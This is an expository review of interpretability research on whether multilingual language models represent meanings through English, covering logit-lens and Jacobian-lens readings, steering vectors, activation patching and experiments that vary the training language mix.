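The debate began with Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave the model prompts with four French words and their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word such as "fleur" ("flower"). They applied the logit lens to the final position after every layer and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent.

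They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2 and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probability of each word and its translation directly. They also tested German, French and Russian as output languages, and a second task in which the model filled a gap in a sentence. For Chinese, all three sizes of Llama 2 gave the same result. Neither the Chinese word nor its English translation had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it near the end. The table shows this for translation into Chinese in the largest model, which has 80 layers.

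| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Language the lens favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | About 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | None |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | English |
| 71 to 80 | Low | Chinese |

For thirty layers, then, the lens reads "flower" in a task that contains no English. Many people took this as proof that the model thinks in English. Wendler and colleagues were more cautious, because the logit lens picks up only the part of an activation that affects word scores. They measured the size of that part with a quantity they call token energy:

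$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(h, u_k) \text{ over all tokens } k}{\text{average of } \cos^2(u_j, u_k) \text{ over all pairs of tokens}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $u_k$ is the vector that the model's final step uses to score token $k$. An activation pointing in the same direction as a typical token vector would have an energy of about 100%. The energy is about 20% in the layers where English dominates and rises to 30% when Chinese becomes dominant. Most of the activation therefore has little to do with the words the lens decodes. That part may contain the context, the output language and aspects of the meaning that no single word expresses.

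A neutral meaning could still produce the English readings if it happened to lie slightly closer to English words. Suppose that a vector for the meaning "flower" gives the English token a score of 6 and the Chinese token a score of 4. The softmax turns this small difference into probabilities of 88% and 12%. If a late layer then adds 5 to the score of the Chinese token because the answer should be in Chinese, "花" rises to 95%. The lens would show English followed by Chinese, although the model never computed the English word or translated it. (The numbers are invented.)

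Wendler and colleagues favour the explanation that the middle layers work with concepts biased towards English, which makes English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

If the logit lens exaggerates English, other methods should find less English in the same activations. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with two alternatives. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer so that its readings match the model's final output. The other method groups activations from text in each language into clusters and checks which cluster a new activation resembles.

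On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than either alternative method did. The gap between the logit lens and the clusters was largest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual model family tested, both methods found little English in the late layers.

Neither alternative settles the question. The tuned lens learns to predict the final answer, so it would hide any detour through English, which is why Wendler and colleagues didn't use it. As for the clusters, an activation can resemble other French activations because it still contains information about the prompt's language, even if the model represents the content as an English word. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method measures a different aspect of the model's processing, and that none directly reveals an internal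 language.

### Do English vectors steer French text better?

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes the best-known case for English. It studied whole sentences and also changed the activations. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.1 70B and Aya 23 35B, tested in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. The materials covered 72 words, with ten example sentences and ten unfinished prompts per word in each language.

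The researchers first had each model complete the prompts and used the logit lens to look for English words in its middle layers. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". To measure this on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4o check whether an exact English equivalent or close synonym of each generated word appeared in the lens readings. For Mandarin, one appeared for 71% of words in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, the most multilingual of the four. Averaged over all four languages, the figure was 68% for Mixtral and 55% for Llama.

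Some of these matches are ambiguous, since "water" is both a Dutch and an English word. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while in Aya and Llama, function words such as prepositions and articles rarely did. In the boat sentence, the lens showed no English "the" before French "le". If the model uses English at all, it therefore seems to do so mainly for content words, rather than composing an English sentence and then translating it.

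The researchers then tested steering. For each topic, they computed a difference-in-means vector in each language, for example by contrasting sentences about "love" with sentences about "hate". They used each vector to steer text in every language. A trial succeeded if the generated sentence contained the target word and didn't stutter or become incoherent.

English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in, though the success rates are shown only as bar charts. On average, steering worked in 20% to 40% of the layers tested, and English vectors depended least on the choice of layer. Vectors for the same topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction.

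Schut and colleagues argue that if the model's concepts were universal, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. This only follows if the vectors are equally good estimates of the concept. Each one comes from a small set of sentences and contains more than the topic:

$$v_{\text{language}} = z_{\text{meaning}} + r_{\text{language}}$$

The remainder $r$ includes features of the language and accidental features of the sentences. If the remainders are equally long and at right angles to each other and to the shared part, a similarity of 0.8 means that each is half as long as the shared part, since $1/(1 + 0.5^2) = 0.8$. A model that processes English best would probably have a smaller remainder in English. The English vector would then steer best even if $z_{\text{meaning}}$ had nothing to do with English.

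Differences in tokenization make this more likely. In Llama 3.1, the English words in the dataset averaged 1.39 tokens, while those in French, German and Dutch averaged between 2.0 and 2.1. A simple test would be to average the French, German, Dutch and Mandarin vectors, which would halve the remainder under the same assumptions. If the average steered as well as the English vector, better estimates would explain the English advantage. If the English vector still steered better, the case that the shared meaning is English would be much stronger.

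The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Schut and colleagues mention parallel research in which English vectors did about as well as those from the text's own language, or slightly better.

Another of their experiments is consistent with a shared meaning that the models tend to express in English. They blended activations from the same question about a capital city in two languages, in varying proportions. The models' accuracy on the blends usually stayed between their accuracies in the two languages, so blending didn't destroy the fact, but the models were most likely to give the city's name in English.

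### Models trained on less English

If the shared space is a product of English, a model that has never been trained on English shouldn't have one. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained four 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90% of the text for one model and as little as 20% for another, with the rest split equally among the other four languages. They trained a fifth model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. The models are small, with about 178 million parameters each.

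To find features, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders. These are like ordinary transcoders, except that a feature found in one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later layers. They then scored how evenly each feature was active across the five languages:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active text samples that are in language $l$. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

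In all four mixtures, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model without English followed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. So models can develop a shared space without English, and without any one language dominating their training.

However, the shared middle space seems to depend on model depth. It appeared in all the 12-layer models, but not in the 4-layer models that the researchers also trained on simple stories, where all layers had similar scores.

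For the models trained partly on English, a high score can't distinguish a neutral feature from an English one that the model uses for every language. If such a model turned all its input into English, its feature for English "flower" would be active in all five languages and score close to 1. English can be ruled out as the basis of the shared space only for the model trained without it.

Increasing the English share raised the overlap between the features of English and those of the other languages from 77% to 84%, although the other languages overlapped even more with one another, at 89%. The models also had fewer frequently active features specific to the dominant language than to the others. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that this is because English is the default output, so the model needs fewer features to select it.

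Similar models trained mostly on another language might lean towards that language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared English-dominated models with models given further training in a second language and models trained from scratch on a different mix of languages. According to Schut and colleagues, the paper found that Swallow and LLM-jp, two models with a lot of Japanese training, were centred on Japanese. The English words in Llama 2 may therefore reflect its training data more than anything special about English.

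### Three ways to change the opposite of "small"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a more detailed test on their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and used a cross-layer transcoder to trace which features led to the answer. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, and other features determined the language of the answer.

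They then changed each of these parts separately. To change the operation, they suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question. The steering was strong, with the synonym features set to six times their level in the English prompt, but about four times was enough to change the answer in every language.

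To change the word, they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again taken from an English prompt. The model answered with the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. Finally, they replaced the features that indicate the language of the context, which changed the language of the answer without changing its meaning. These two edits correspond to the word swap and language swap that Deng and colleagues made in Gemma 2 2B.

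The edits show that the model can use content from an English prompt when it answers in French or Chinese. But this would also be true if the shared features were English, and the researchers didn't report swapping features from a French or Chinese prompt into an English one. Feature activity gives some further support for sharing, since 20 of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual were active in all three prompts, although only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

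English mattered most clearly at the output. The largeness features often had a stronger direct effect on "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Those equivalents depended more on additional features that produce words in a particular language. English quotation marks made "large" more likely indirectly, by activating features that suppressed others that would have made it less likely. The researchers conclude that the model's features are genuinely multilingual but that English is the default output. This default could produce the logit lens readings from Llama 2 without any translation into English.

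The researchers also compared the features active in paragraphs with those active in their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite pattern, so the increase seems to come from shared meaning. Experiments with very short prompts may therefore underestimate how much a model shares between languages.

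### The Jacobian lens

A newer method for reading middle layers again finds English words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens. Unlike the logit lens, this method first estimates how a small change in a middle layer usually affects the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

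The average covers a thousand prompts and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. $U$ is the matrix that turns the final activation into word scores. The result is a list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

In one example, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大. They then swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model answered 长 ("long").

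This is stronger evidence than a reading alone, because exchanging directions identified by English words affected a Chinese answer. The researchers say that the model "in some sense" thinks in English. But this is only one example, and the direction for "big" need not be English in origin. It is whatever makes the model more likely to say "big", and a neutral meaning of largeness would do that. Exchanging it for "long" would then change the neutral meaning too. It would be useful to repeat the exchange with the directions for French "grand" and "long". If those worked equally well on the Chinese prompt, the English words would just be labels for a shared meaning.

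The lens also favours English for a reason that has little to do with how the model works. Its basic form has one direction per token, so it can only name single-token words, although the researchers describe extensions to longer ones. English words are more often single tokens. In the dataset that Schut and colleagues used, 55 of 75 English words were single tokens in Llama 3.1, compared with 17 of 64 German words. Claude splits text differently, but if it also keeps more English words whole, the lens may show an English word simply because the equivalent in another language isn't a single token.

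The other source of bias is the text used for the average. If most of the thousand prompts were in English, the lens would measure what an activation leads the model to say in mostly English contexts. In *J-space, open models*, an informal set of experiments that an AI agent ran largely on its own, Elie notes that changing the text changes the measurement. The six experiments don't cover the language of the words, so they don't show how large this bias is.

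The readings capture a small part of an activation, but that part is close to words and can have a large effect on the model's output. In Anthropic's tests, the part of a concept's vector that the lens can express accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variance. Swapping that part brought the intended answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. These tests didn't compare languages, so they don't show whether that part is specifically English.

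The same English words can also come from quite different directions. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) looked for the direction that separates normal assistant behaviour from role-playing in each of 31 languages, using Qwen3-32B, an open model from a Chinese company. When they broke each direction down with the Jacobian lens, the first word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages and another English noun in four more. But the directions' similarity to the English one ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, while two separate estimates for English had a similarity of 0.97. A persona is very different from the meaning of "red", but this result is a reason not to treat the same English label as proof of the same representation.

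### "Love" without French

When Deng and colleagues removed the French component, the model answered "Love" instead of "Amour". The question was in English and contained the word "love", so the model could have simply copied it. The answer may also reflect a shared English meaning that the model could no longer translate.

Copying doesn't require the model to process the word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues found attention heads that copy tokens even when the text is nonsense. Wendler and colleagues tested a task in which Llama 2 only had to repeat a word, and the early rise of English was weaker there. For Chinese, the correct word rose at the same time as its English equivalent or faster.

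Another possible explanation is that, without the features for producing French, the model answers in the language of the question, which is English. The result is therefore consistent with plain copying, with answering in the language of the prompt, and with English as a general default.

One prompt could distinguish between these three explanations. The researchers could ask in German for the French translation of Spanish "amor" and remove the French component. Copying would produce "amor", the influence of the prompt's language would favour "Liebe", and an English default would produce "love". They would have to check that the component still works in German prompts, since they collected it from prompts with English words.

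### What would separate the explanations

Most of these findings are compatible. A model can use the same features for a meaning in several languages, connect those features more strongly to English words than to words in other languages, and handle articles and grammar mainly in the output language. That would explain the English readings in Llama 2, the default to English in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the difference between nouns and function words. The model trained without English shows that a shared space doesn't depend on English, but the Llama 2 readings make it unlikely that all models represent meanings equally close to each of their languages.

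It is harder to tell whether a model's meanings lean towards English only at the output or throughout its processing. Researchers could test this with meanings that English doesn't distinguish. German uses "kennen" for knowing a person and "wissen" for knowing a fact, and French makes a similar distinction with "connaître" and "savoir", but English uses "know" for both. Researchers could take the middle-layer activation for each German verb from a German prompt and patch it into a prompt that asks for a French word. If the model reliably answered "connaître" for "kennen" and "savoir" for "wissen", the activations would have to contain more than the English word "know".

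That would rule out literal translation through English, but not a bias towards it. Researchers could look for a bias by counting mistakes. A model whose meanings are biased towards English should confuse "connaître" and "savoir" (both "know" in English) more often than equally common pairs that English keeps apart. In models that differ only in their training mix, such as those of Harrasse and colleagues, these confusions should also become more frequent as the share of English rises. However, those models may be too small to translate well enough for the test.

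## Why does the transfer work better for some languages and some words?

How well the transfer works depends partly on how much text the model was trained on in each language and partly on how common the word is. Some words are also harder to transfer because their translations cover different ranges of meaning, or because they look like an unrelated word in another language.

Much of the evidence comes from Körner and colleagues, who repeated the averaging experiment of Dumas and colleagues on EuroLLM-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters built mainly for European languages. They ran the experiment at 26 checkpoints, or saved stages of the model's training.

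### Four ways to get the same word

The words came from Multi-SimLex, a collection with human translations in 13 languages. The researchers used 398 different nouns to form 256 pairs of a prompted word and a target word. In their illustration, the prompt asks for the French translation of "seelik", Estonian for "skirt", and the patch makes the model write "moulin", French for "mill". The answers in the actual experiments were in English, Russian or Chinese.

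The researchers compared four ways of getting the target word.

| Setting | Source of the target word's meaning |
|---|---|
| Languages seen in training | An average over many language pairs, without English or either language of the edited prompt |
| English copying | A prompt that repeats an English word |
| Same language pair | A prompt that translates the target word between the same two languages as the edited prompt |
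| No patch | The target word itself, in an ordinary translation prompt |

For French to English, the first setting uses Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. Translating each of these into each of the others gives 7 × 6 = 42 language pairs. (Cantonese isn't officially in the training data, but the model handles it well because it is close to Mandarin.)

The researchers scored whole words because words such as "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. They let the model write five tokens and checked the result against the expected translation. A longer answer counted if it began with the expected word, such as "absence of desire" for "absence". They don't say whether the match had to end at a word boundary; if it didn't, "organizer" would still count as "organ".

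The accuracies appear only in plots, without exact numbers, so only the rankings are clear. With 256 word pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which makes small differences between settings hard to interpret.

### How early does sharing appear?

EuroLLM was trained on four trillion tokens, and the first checkpoint came after about 48 billion (1.2%). From the early checkpoints on, patching in the average worked at least as well as ordinary translation for most language pairs.

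That is easy to achieve while the model still translates badly. Early in training, it often copied the input word instead of translating it, and by the second checkpoint it could copy English words consistently. But the two methods stayed close as translation improved, which is harder to explain if the model first built separate meanings for each language and merged them much later.

English copying worked best at first when the answer was in English. When the answer was in Chinese or Russian, the averages without English did as well or better. This is some evidence against the view that the shared meaning is simply the English word, though averaging over 42 pairs may also give a cleaner vector than a single pair.

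Patches from the same language pair did no better than ordinary translation, and sometimes did worse, especially for languages with little training text. These vectors come from the right languages, so patching itself probably causes the drop in performance. Körner and colleagues suspect that some information about the prompted word remains after the patch.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found a clearer early stage in which languages are separate. They studied the neurons (individual feed-forward units) of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters. Separately for each language, they found the 500 neurons whose activity best distinguished sentences with a given concept from sentences without it. They did this for 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy".

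Late in training, two languages shared an average of 83 out of 500 of these neurons. The model has roughly 100,000 neurons of this kind, so two random sets of 500 would share only two or three. Most of the shared neurons were in the middle layers.

The researchers then took the neurons they had found for a concept using Spanish text, set them to their typical values in sentences about that concept, and let the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model mostly wrote Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it mostly wrote English, including a passage about strong earthquakes in Japan. The same neurons no longer determined the language. A run without steering at each checkpoint would show how much of the English was the model's default.

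Riemenschneider and Frank counted the languages of these texts but judged their content from examples, which vary in quality. One sample from the Chinese earthquake neurons mentions risk to a city and its infrastructure, but the part they print doesn't mention an earthquake.

The two studies may be compatible, because EuroLLM could have gone through a language-specific stage before its first checkpoint. Körner and colleagues raise this problem for Apertus 8B, whose first available checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens, when the patches already worked. They also tested OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on English text with small, accidental amounts of other languages and has a checkpoint after only one billion tokens. In that model, the averaged patches improved gradually, and English copying generally did better.

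### Languages with more training text

The languages in the EuroLLM experiments had very different shares of the training data.

| Language | Share of training data |
|---|---|
| English | 50%, then 32.5% in the last phase |
| Spanish, French | About 6% each |
| Chinese | 3% to 4% |
| Russian, Polish | 2% to 3% each |
| Estonian, Finnish | About 1% each |
| Cantonese, Swahili, Welsh | None |

Accuracy in ordinary translation followed these shares, and the model largely failed at Swahili and Welsh. With patching, the input language mattered much less, because the patch replaces most of what the model has computed from the input word. But accuracy from Swahili to English fluctuated more between checkpoints than accuracy for other pairs, perhaps because the worked examples in the prompt were still in Swahili.

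The output language mattered more. Patching improved on ordinary translation most for English, less for Chinese and least for Russian. Körner and colleagues think this reflects how well the model can turn a shared meaning into words in each language. The scoring may also put Russian at a disadvantage. Russian nouns change their endings with case and number, so the model can produce the right noun with the wrong ending and fail an exact match. Grammatical errors made up a larger share of the Russian failures. With only three output languages, the experiment can't separate the effects of script, grammar and each language's share of the training data.

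Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, conclude from earlier studies that meaning and language are easiest to separate in languages the model was trained on extensively. But more text might help simply because the model learns each word better. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* reports that even models trained separately on single languages resemble each other more when trained on more data.

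The last tenth of EuroLLM's training suggests a way to help smaller languages. Until then, most translated texts in the training data paired English with another language. In the last phase, the texts paired many languages directly with each other. Ordinary translation improved, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. With patching, the model gave the exact expected word more often, while the share of synonyms stayed about the same.

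Körner and colleagues credit the new translated texts, but the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4%, cut web text from 77% to 46.6%, and reduced the share of English at the same time. Any of these changes could have helped. Repeating the last phase with the old translated texts and everything else unchanged would show how much the new texts contributed.

### When do models keep languages apart?

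A language's share of the training data can't be the whole explanation, because models can fail to transfer what they learn between two languages even when they have equal amounts of text in each. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) studied this with small models, most with about two million parameters, trained on facts such as the city or year of someone's birth, written in two invented languages. Each language had its own sentence patterns, but names, cities and years were the same in both.

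The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language in which they had learned them. In the other language, their accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. The researchers traced the difference to two properties of the data:

- **Informativeness:** how much knowing the language helps to predict the fact. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, for example.
- **Extractability:** how easy the language is to recognise. Greek is easy because it has its own alphabet.

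If the language is useful and easy to recognise, the model tends to learn to tell the languages apart before it learns the facts, and then represents the same fact separately in each one.

Blum and colleagues tested informativeness by adding the same new facts to two versions of a dataset. In one version, they distributed the facts so that each city or year became equally common in both languages. In the other, they increased the existing imbalances. Transfer was consistently worse in the imbalanced version, even though both had the same number of translated facts.

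To test extractability, they split the text into single characters, so that a model had to process more tokens before it could recognise the language, and transfer improved. When they wrote one of the languages in capitals, it became easy to recognise again and transfer got worse.

They also measured how far each model had merged its languages:

$$U = \text{average of } \frac{\text{similarity of a fact's activations across languages}}{\text{similarity of its activations within one language}}$$

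One score divides the similarity across languages by the similarity within a language. If these are 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 0.75. The score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. However, even an untrained model scores about 1, because it hasn't learned to distinguish the languages, so the score is only useful alongside evidence that the model has learned the facts.

There is some evidence that this applies to real models. Four open models with three to seven billion parameters gave answers to factual questions that were more consistent with their English ones in languages that shared more tokens with English (average correlation 0.69). Shared tokens make languages harder to tell apart, but related languages also share more tokens, so the correlation doesn't isolate the cause.

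These experiments concern facts, and each city had the same name in both languages, so they don't show how a model comes to connect "love" with "amour". But they give a reason to expect weaker sharing for languages with their own script, and for words whose typical contexts differ a lot between languages.

### Rare words and near misses

Common words were easier to transfer than rare ones. Körner and colleagues checked this for answers in English, for which they had the best frequency estimates. The model translated the most common words correctly early in training and rarely got worse at them. It almost never produced some of the rarer ones.

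Frequency mattered much less in ordinary translation. For French and Spanish input, patching even did worse than ordinary translation on the rarest words. The model may be able to translate a rare word directly without representing it the same way across languages. Rarity can't explain why Deng and colleagues had so much trouble with "fish", since all eleven of their words are common.

To find out what went wrong, Körner and colleagues had native speakers label the answers that the averaged patches produced. They labelled all the English and Chinese answers, but the Russian answers for only 111 of the 256 target words. The table shows the labels for answers that didn't match exactly.

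| Label | Expected word | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym, counted as correct | outlander | foreigner |
| Different grammatical form | actor | actress |
| Broader term | liquor | drink |
| Narrower term | insect | honeybee |
| Another member of the same category | skirt | dress |
| Untranslated | culture | cultura |
| Related idea | archer | arrow |
| Wrong | aunt | sheep |

On 120 English test answers, the three annotators had an agreement score of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is reasonably good for categories that can be hard to tell apart.

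The researchers treat every answer between "synonym" and "wrong" as partly correct. Such answers were more common than completely wrong ones for every language pair they labelled, which suggests that the patch often transfers part of a meaning even when it doesn't produce the right word. "Cultura" is a doubtful case, however, because it has the right meaning but is in the wrong language, which a word swap should avoid.

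Broader terms were more common than narrower ones, as expected if the patch contains a vague version of the meaning. Other members of the same category were also common. "Skirt" and "dress" fit into many of the same sentences, so distinguishing them helps a model less in learning to predict text than distinguishing "aunt" from "sheep" does.

### "Avocat", "mañana" and "femme"

The earlier example of "avocat" suggests that some improvements came from choosing a different sense of a word. The averaged patch changed the answer for "avocat" from "avocado" to "attorney", the correct answer in the dataset, and the answer for Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow".

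In the patched run, the prompt contains the French word for something else, and the meaning comes from words such as Spanish "abogado", which means only "lawyer", so the model doesn't have to interpret "avocat". The ordinary translation prompt is harder because it gives the model a single ambiguous word with nothing to show which sense is intended.

Averaging also weakens an unwanted sense. Suppose one of the seven input languages uses the same word for the intended sense and the unwanted one, and its vectors represent both equally. That language makes up a seventh of the average, so the unwanted sense has a weight of only 1/14, or about 7%.

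Some answers counted as errors are valid translations. The dataset gives "femme" as the French for "wife", but the word also means "woman", which is how the model translated it. A patch that included Polish "żona", which means only "wife", might well change the answer to "wife". This would raise accuracy even though "woman" was already a valid translation.

Körner and colleagues also list "pécheur" ("sinner"), which the model translated as "fisherman". Here the model confused two words with different accents, "pécheur" and "pêcheur" ("fisherman"), rather than choosing between two senses of one word.

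### Words that are spelled alike

Patching also stopped the model from copying some words that exist in both languages. Without a patch, it copied French "tour", "coin" (which means "corner") and "course" (for which the dataset expected "racing"). With a patch, it translated "tour" as "tower", as expected. The model can't copy the French word in the patched run because the prompt doesn't contain it.

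The worked examples may have encouraged copying. In one French-to-English prompt that Körner and colleagues print, three of the five examples ("animal", "base" and "cage") are spelled the same in both languages. These examples could lead a model to repeat a word whenever English has one that looks the same. Repeating the experiment with examples that are spelled differently in the two languages would show how much of the copying comes from the prompt.

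Larger models also have trouble with such words. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) reports that the tested models tended to choose the meaning from the language with more training data. German "Angel", for example, means "fishing rod" but is spelled like English "angel". In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025), Llama 2 classified 83% of cognates correctly, but only 55% of words that look alike but differ in meaning.

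In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this comes from the vocabulary. They trained small models on Dutch and English and varied whether a word found in both languages had one vocabulary entry or two. Some of these words mean the same in both languages, like "winter", while others don't, like "brand", which is Dutch for "fire".

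When Dutch and English shared one entry for a word, its activations in Dutch and English sentences were similar whether or not the meanings matched. When each language had its own entry, the activations were less similar, even for words like "winter" that mean the same in both. Words with a shared entry were also easier to predict than comparable words found in only one language, whether or not their meanings matched, mainly because the model had been trained on the shared entry more often.

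Similar activations for identically spelled words are therefore weak evidence of a shared meaning. The patching results for Russian and Chinese answers are stronger evidence, because a model can't produce "башня" or "塔" (both "tower") by copying Latin letters.

### Do equivalent words mean the same thing?

A successful word swap only requires the shared representation to contain enough information to select the target word, which may be less than the word's full meaning in either language.

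The word "you" in Deng and colleagues' experiments shows the difference. French has "tu" and "vous", German has "du" and "Sie", and Spanish has a similar choice. A component shared across the three languages can represent the person being addressed, but something else has to determine how formal the answer is. The "femme" example is the reverse, since two English meanings lead to the same French word.

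Training a model on a second language may also change how it represents words in the first. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages. They compared where 1,000 English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as "white" to "red".

The researchers first rotated one model's activations to match the other's, using 3,000 common English words that weren't among the test concepts. For each scale, they then calculated

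$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} \left|\, x_w^{A} \cdot u^{A} - x_w^{B} \cdot u^{B} \,\right|$$

where $x_w$ is the activation for concept $w$ in model $A$ or $B$, $u$ is the direction of the scale in that model, and $N$ is the number of concepts. If "wedding dress" is at 3 in one model and at 5 in the other, it adds 2 to the sum.

Two English-only models also differ if they start from different random numbers. The researchers subtracted this difference to estimate the effect of the second language. The table shows the median effect across the eight languages.

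| What the two models had in common | Ordinary difference | Extra difference with a second language |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English, different documents | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training, same documents | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training, different documents | 3.20 | 0.32 |

The extra difference was positive in all 32 comparisons and largest in the middle layers, where models also share the most between languages. Different second languages could move the same concept towards opposite ends of a scale.

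The effect is small, though, at 7% to 17% of the ordinary difference. That ordinary difference comes from only three pairs of English-only models, and the researchers used the same reference for many comparisons. If it were too low, all of those comparisons would look more positive than they should. They also trained only one model for each combination of second language and training condition, so more runs are needed to establish the effect's size.

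The transfer also occurs with concepts that aren't culturally loaded. Ordinary physical words, such as those for body parts, shifted by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.39 for the main set. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test whether any of these shifts change what a model writes.

Patching could show whether a model keeps two meanings distinct when it translates them with the same word. Researchers could separately patch the meanings of Polish "żona" ("wife") and "kobieta" ("woman") into a prompt that asks for a French word. Both should give "femme". Researchers could then patch the same meanings into a prompt that asks for a definition in French. If only one definition mentioned marriage, the model would have kept a distinction that doesn't show in its one-word answers.

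## Does a meaning found in one language steer ordinary text in another?

A meaning found in one language often steers ordinary text in another when the "meaning" is a tone, an attitude or a figure of speech. There is much less evidence that the meaning of a particular word carries over. In most of the experiments so far, the model gave a very short answer, and the test was whether it contained a word such as "rouge". In the experiments below, the model usually writes whole sentences or paragraphs, and the researchers check whether the text as a whole has become, for example, more negative or more metaphorical.

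### From contrasting texts to a vector

Steering free text usually relies on difference-in-means vectors, which researchers compute from texts that express a concept and texts that express its opposite:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{x \in D^{+}} \bar h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{x \in D^{-}} \bar h(x), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $D^{+}$ and $D^{-}$ are the two sets of texts, and $\bar h(x)$ is one activation that summarises text $x$, such as the average over its tokens at a chosen layer. To test transfer, researchers compute $v$ using texts from only one language, say Spanish, and add $\alpha v$ to the residual stream while the model processes text in another, say German.

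The steering strength $\alpha$ means something different here than in the word swaps. Researchers often rescale $v$ to the typical length of an activation at that layer, so a strength of 0.25 adds a vector about a quarter as long as the activation.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed such vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty. For each pair, two language models wrote 1,000 stories per side in English, Mandarin Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German. Each story had a counterpart on the other side with the same characters and situation, so the two differed mainly in the concept.

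One of these pairs is love and hate. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B for a short post on whether homework helps children. The model called homework "a valuable tool for academic growth" when they added the vector for love, and "a harmful practice" when they reversed it. Neither post contains the word "love" or "hate". This vector produces approval, unlike the component for "love" that Deng and colleagues used, which produces the word "amour".

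These vectors pool all five languages, so steering with them doesn't test transfer from one language to another. The researchers did test whether a vector built from four of the languages could detect the concept in the fifth. It ranked a story expressing the concept above one expressing its opposite in more than 99% of comparisons. Matching words couldn't explain this, since the fifth language mostly uses different ones. But detecting a concept with a direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it writes.

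### Metaphors carried from one language to another

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector from one language steers text in another in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, using four models with about 8 to 32 billion parameters and six languages (English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German). For each language and figure of speech, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activation for literal image captions from the average for figurative sentences, with up to 500 of each. They then gave the model a literal caption to continue in another language and added the vector at every token of the prompt. Another language model judged whether the continuation contained the figure of speech.

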